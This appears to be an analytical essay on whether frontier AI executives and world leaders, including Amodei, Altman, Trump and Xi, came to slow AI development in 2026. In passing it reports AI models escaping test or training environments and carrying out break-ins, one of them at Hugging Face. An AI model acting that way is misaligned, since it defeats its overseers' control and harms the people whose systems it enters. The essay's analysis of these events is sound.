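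In September, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives outsiders another way to check its pace. It reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic expects these figures to shift if developers coordinate on pacing, so if they change little after an agreement, the agreement is probably not restraining developers much.

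### Conviction, incidents, staff and business

The summer's security incidents best explain the timing of the early pauses. OpenAI stopped work in August and again in September, each time after a model got out of its test or training environment. Anthropic's summer pauses followed break-ins by its models. Any company that feared lawsuits or angry customers might have done the same, whatever its chief executive thought about the future of humanity. But Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the November delay. If so, that delay is the clearest case of a developer slowing down without an immediate failure to fix.

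Staff pressure probably contributed. Siddiqui mentions resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers as background to Altman's remarks on a joint pause, and OpenAI's employees showed in November 2023 that they could defeat the board. Amodei also relies on such pressure. He asks people who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. But the chief scientist of OpenAI and a founder of Anthropic signed the staff statement, so one cannot separate pressure on the leadership from the leadership's own views.

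Business interest is harder to rule out as a motive. OpenAI was short of computing power in September, so it may have had less to lose than usual by pausing training. Better protection for Anthropic's model weights also protects its most valuable property from competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when he proposed slowing it. A general slowdown would favour whoever was ahead. 罗 likewise observes that the companies asking everyone to slow down were the ones developing AI fastest.

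Several facts do not fit a purely commercial explanation. Pachocki and Kaplan gave away information useful to rivals. Altman put off a share sale that would have raised money, though he may have had other reasons for waiting. Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop most state rules, and he wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have complied with AI legislation. A company trying to escape regulation would want the opposite on both. Mowshowitz (2026) criticises much of Amodei's essay in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but strongly agrees with him on these two points.

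The most plausible account combines these motives. Both men had long believed that AI was dangerous. The incidents and the acceleration made the danger seem urgent, and the support of their senior staff made it easier to act. Commercial interest limited how much they did alone.

### The argument about handing over the lead

On 18 November, signatories of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They objected that the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers pointed to the pause commitment it had dropped in February. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and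 the psychologist Steven Pinker. After the summer's incidents, Gizmodo had accused frontier developers more broadly of paying lip service to a coordinated slowdown while continuing to train and release models.

The companies reply that restraint by one developer mostly gives another the lead. Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. OpenAI said that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that careful companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind. The day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind, a competitor, credited self-improvement for the latest advance in its Gemini models.

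RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated the reply with hypothetical numbers. Suppose AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60 per cent if some other company does. If Anthropic alone stopped, the chance of a good outcome would fall by 20 points, even though continuing would carry an appalling 20 per cent risk of disaster. The calculation is sound, but it assumes that the others would go just as fast without Anthropic. If Anthropic's departure let them slow down enough to raise their chance to 80 per cent, stopping would not lower the chance of a good outcome.

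Amodei concedes part of this objection, writing that being ahead makes Anthropic's good example more influential but "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks the company therefore draws rivals into both a race to superintelligence and a race towards better safety practices, and he considers even the best of those practices woefully inadequate. He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place, as Amodei acknowledges.

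The companies' reply is much stronger against a long pause than against a short one. OpenAI paused some work in August, while Anthropic was publicly refusing to slow down, and OpenAI was still one of the leading developers in December. Anthropic judged that it could manage a six-week pause. Both cases show that a company can do more alone than it had promised, though not that it could stop for a year and keep its position.

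Lifland rejects the companies' argument for a different reason. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so no slowdown within the United States would be enough. He wants developers to pause their research as soon as possible, partly to convince the Chinese government that the United States is serious, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. If China kept racing, he would have development resume as slowly as the competition allowed. Amodei disagrees with him mainly over how hard the technical problem is. Amodei believes careful work can make the risks "very small", so he would keep building throughout.

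### Amodei and Altman on the four questions

The public has no diaries or minutes from 2026 to compare with these essays, which were meant to influence staff, investors and governments. There is an older private record for Altman. In a May 2015 email, released through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. His argument about the lead is therefore at least as old as OpenAI, not an excuse he invented in 2026. Amodei was publishing research on AI risks by 2016. Like Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons, both men's fear of AI goes back years, and only its urgency could be new.

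There is better evidence for Amodei than for Altman that a change of mind came before a slowdown. Amodei announced his change of mind in September, and the main delay began in November. His company's smaller pauses came before the essay, but he named the break-in at Hugging Face as one of the events that had persuaded him. Altman's two pauses each followed an incident at his own company, so it is less clear whether a new belief came before them.

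Neither man clearly went against what his advisers wanted. Clark and Favaro had called for a coordinated slowdown three months before Amodei did, Kaplan had signed the staff statement, and Pachocki had proposed shared limits a week before Altman and Brockman. Both went against their companies' immediate commercial interests, but for weeks rather than years. The November delay is a small exception to Mowshowitz's earlier conclusion that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

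The replacement test gives little reason to think that either Amodei or Altman was indispensable. Amodei's most likely replacement would be another founder, such as Kaplan or Clark, and both had publicly supported pacing before Amodei wrote his first essay. At OpenAI, Brockman signed the same proposal as Altman. In November 2023, OpenAI's board appointed a more cautious chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had said a few months earlier that AI development should slow to a small fraction of its speed. He held the job for only a few days, so he had no chance to try this.

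## What heads of government have believed and done about AI risk

A head of government could help impose rules on every developer in a country, while a chief executive can slow only one company. Joe Biden, Rishi Sunak, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have all acknowledged since 2023 that AI carries risks. Of the three Western leaders, only Biden responded by placing a legal duty on frontier developers, and that duty lasted less than fifteen months.

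### Biden's order and a film at Camp David

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No model known at the time had needed that much computation. The order did not limit training or require permission to release a model, but it gave officials information they would have needed to restrain AI later.

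Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film, a rogue AI sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" after the film. Biden had also seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a person's voice from a few seconds of speech.

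The film probably strengthened a policy that was already under way. It opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023, after Biden had met AI executives in May and outside experts in June. On 21 July seven companies gave him voluntary commitments on testing and security, and the White House said it was already drafting an order. Reed also made his remark to a reporter as the order came out, when he had good reason to present the president as personally engaged. The remark is a signal in Jervis's sense, and historians do not yet have a diary or minutes to check it against.

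Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Biden had done little to entrench it. Congress had not passed its reporting rules into law, and the Commerce Department had proposed a regulation requiring regular reports in September 2024 but never completed it. Trump's officials kept the government's AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

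The 2024 election offers a fairly direct test of whether a different president would have acted differently. Kamala Harris, who lost to Trump, was Biden's vice president and had represented the United States at Sunak's summit on AI safety. She would very probably have kept Biden's order. The choice of president therefore decided whether developers still had to report, although it is much less clear that reporting would have led to limits.

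### Sunak and the Bletchley summit

Sunak, the British prime minister, seems to have become more worried about AI during 2023. In March his government published plans for light regulation that paid little attention to catastrophic risks. In May he met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. In a speech that October, he said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. The speech also served his ambition for Britain to lead the world on the subject.

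On 1 and 2 November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". He also set up an institute to test new AI models. But he argued against rushing to regulate, and the declaration did not commit its signatories to slowing AI development.

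Sunak lost the general election in July 2024. The new Labour government had promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. In February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, like the United States, declined to sign the declaration of a later summit in Paris. The institute has lasted best of everything Sunak started. It had staff, a budget and working relationships with developers, and a new government could use it without sharing Sunak's fears.

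### Trump in September 2026

In February 2024, before he revoked Biden's order, Trump told Fox Business that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there". His main example was a fake video in which he appeared to endorse a product, rather than the risk that people could lose control of the technology.

By September 2026 Trump was dismissing such fears. On the 14th, two days after Amodei called for slower development, he wrote on his social network that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In the post, quoted at length in *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown* (Chitwood, 2026), he mocked Amodei for posing as a "perfect little angel". He also claimed that a conspiracy against AI and data centres was making China happy, and that the government already had ample criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

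On 22 September, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. He promised to encourage the technology and rejected global control of it. Stan (2026), in *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’*, could not find an official transcript that day and noted that news outlets' versions differed in places. The accounts agree on the new name, but only one outlet carried the line "whoever wins super intelligence wins". Trump had said much the same to reporters in Ireland earlier that month, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

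Two days after the speech, Trump welcomed Xi to Washington. Their governments agreed to create a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "SI" and the Chinese one to "AI". The White House had said the two sides agreed on the new term.

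Some commentators compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that the governments did not say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to report. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

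### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump had lunch with technology executives, including Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. He then published a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies also promised to work to keep their systems from hacking other people's.

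Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Neither report mentions a penalty for breaking the accord or any limit on the pace of development, although several leaders of the signatory companies had endorsed a slowdown two weeks earlier. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

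Trump had political reasons to act before the congressional elections on 3 November. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good. Many communities also opposed new data centres, which Trump supported. But MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports him, had received some of its biggest personal donations of 2025 from people who run or invest in AI companies, according to The Straits Times. Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million. A voluntary accord let Trump respond to voters without imposing anything on these donors.

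He also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. Such a board could matter more than the accord if it had the power to stop a release, but he did not describe its powers or name any members.

### October and November

Trump's remarks continued to vary. On 2 October, a week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had rejected the kind of cooperation the new dialogue was meant to allow. In mid-October he spoke of AI becoming "too super", and on 9 November he claimed its risks were exaggerated.

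The next day Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the dialogue as protection against shared risks. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent told an audience in New York that the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He had also worked on the incident channel in meetings with Chinese officials before the September summit. Bessent may therefore have had more to do with the cooperation than Trump did, much as Shultz turned Reagan's wish for talks into policy. But Reagan's diary shows that he wanted the talks, and no comparable record exists for Trump.

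On 19 November Trump met Xi again, in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. He told the other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A day later he said he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported.

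### Whether the dialogue met

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in September 2026, during trade talks shortly before Xi's visit. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). In their summit statements, the two governments promised another exchange, "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one.

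No public evidence shows that this session took place. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman would not give a date and referred a reporter to the responsible department, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported. The talks were still due on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It also reported that nobody had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. A caption on an opinion article by Gilad Abiri (2026), published on the Chinese news site Caixin on 24 November, still described the session as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have announced a meeting or a result by early December. Officials may have met privately or counted the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange.

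The agenda would have been substantial. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, suggested that the two sides first define a major risk and decide which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what would follow if it did not. Agreeing on these definitions would make verification easier, but each side would still need a way to detect incidents the other had hidden.

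The clearest reported result from Shenzhen is an agreement between Trump and Xi that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Bessent described it to CNBC, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement limits one use of AI, not how capable the systems become. Biden and Xi similarly affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

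In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May without announcing any agreement. Biden therefore took much the same steps with China as Trump did, although the two had quite different views about regulating AI.

### Conversion, bargaining or fluctuation

Trump's remarks in these months changed too quickly to show a lasting conversion. In seven weeks he went from rejecting safety work with China to announcing it, and within about a month he went from "too super" to "exaggerated". The timing also counts against a conversion in September. Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). That agreement came before the summer's break-ins by AI models and the executives' public calls for a slowdown.

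Trump's policy was steadier than his language. Throughout the autumn he opposed binding rules at home and global rules, supported more data centres and described AI as a race with China. He agreed only to talks, a communication channel and a voluntary accord, all of which left American developers free to continue. None of these required him to override his advisers or donors, whereas Gorbachev had overridden his generals. Trump's remarks about danger could have changed from day to day without much effect on what the government did.

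Bargaining explains part of the cooperation with China. In September the two governments discussed AI alongside tariffs in their trade talks, and Trump has an interest in good relations with Xi while those talks continue. But he did not ease the contest over technology in return. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) likewise describes warm gestures between the leaders but no settlement over chips.

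Trump therefore seems to have consistently promoted AI, while his remarks about its dangers have fluctuated and he has done some bargaining with Xi that required him to give up little. This judgement rests on public statements, which can mislead. Only records released much later showed how sincerely Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Trump could privately fear AI despite what he posts. If so, that fear had not changed his policy by early December.

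### Xi's statements and the Qiushi essay

Xi has been much more consistent in public. When he opened the Washington summit, he said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". According to the official Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), he repeated the point in Shenzhen and asked for closer coordination against the security risks of AI. That account includes neither a specific safety measure nor the military agreement that Bessent described.

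China had already used the phrase about human control in October 2023, in its Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles for other governments to endorse. Its appearance in 2026 therefore cannot show that Xi had recently changed his mind. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, he called for systems to warn of AI risks and respond to emergencies. He also urged the country to become self-reliant in chips and software, so his concern about safety did not lead him to want less AI.

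In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, on the practical challenges of governing AI went further. It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

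Qiushi publishes Xi's own speeches, and its editors probably wouldn't print such a warning if they thought the leadership objected to it. The essay is therefore good evidence that Chinese officials are now allowed to discuss human extinction as a serious policy problem. It is weak evidence of what Xi believes, because he may not have read it, and party journals also publish arguments to prepare officials for a policy or to influence foreign readers.

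Several motives could explain Xi's statements. He may fear losing control of AI, as the leader of a party that values control very highly. He may want the United States to slow down while Chinese companies catch up, or want China to look responsible while Trump rejects global rules. Historians of Gorbachev could separate such motives because they had Politburo notes and Chernyaev's diary. Similar records for Xi are not available and may not be for decades.

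His actions could reveal more before then. If China stopped one of its leading developers from training a more capable model, or let foreign inspectors into a data centre, it would give up something valuable. A government that wanted only to delay its rival would be unlikely to do either. Xi gives up very little by calling for human control, whatever he believes.

### Attempts to persuade politicians

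Some campaigners have set out to change politicians' minds. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on superintelligent AI, sends staff to brief legislators one at a time. Leticia García Martínez, who ran many of its British meetings, reported briefing more than 70 members of the country's parliaments between late 2024 and May 2025, and finding that very few were up to date on AI or its risks. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed the group's call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

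This is a large number for a small group, but it does not measure how many minds the briefings changed. Legislators who agree to a meeting about AI risk are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the invitation. There was also no randomly chosen comparison group that went without briefings, as some Brazilian mayors did in the experiment on tax letters. A backbencher also risks little by signing a statement. When the total passed 100, the government had still not introduced its promised bill.

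Written arguments about AI risk can reach senior politicians. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI systems take over AI research and, in one of its two endings, kill everyone. Douthat asked whether the United States might have to pause. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Three months earlier, he had told the AI summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

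Vance answered like the lone convert in an assurance game. He took the danger seriously enough to discuss it, but his doubt about China kept him from supporting a pause. Evidence that China would also hold back might have changed his mind where a better argument about the danger might not. Campaigners who brief legislators in one country cannot supply much of that evidence.

Executives have had far better access to leaders than campaigners have. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI's dangers on 23 September. Altman, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk attended the state dinner for Xi the next day, and Trump had his lunch with the executives five days after the dinner. Nobody has published what they told him in private. He signed the accord the day of the lunch but opposed binding regulation both before and after. Trump also heard conflicting advice, since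 Amodei wanted a slowdown while others, such as Sacks, thought the companies could police themselves.

Scientists have also appealed to Congress. In mid-September Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told senators that they had about a year to act. Senators can at least begin to act without a president's leadership, but they face their own obstacles.

### A bill that one senator blocked

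Supporters of a Senate bill to make AI safety reviews mandatory tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects. One senator objected, so the bill did not pass, regardless of what Trump or any company head believed. Even if a campaign had persuaded 99 senators, the remaining one could have kept the bill from passing this way.

Despite the objection, the Senate's leaders can still schedule a debate and a vote on the bill. It would need the usual sixty votes to end debate, and the House of Representatives would also have to pass it. Leaders seldom use their limited time on legislation they expect the president to veto, so Trump's opposition to binding rules can stop a bill well before it reaches him.
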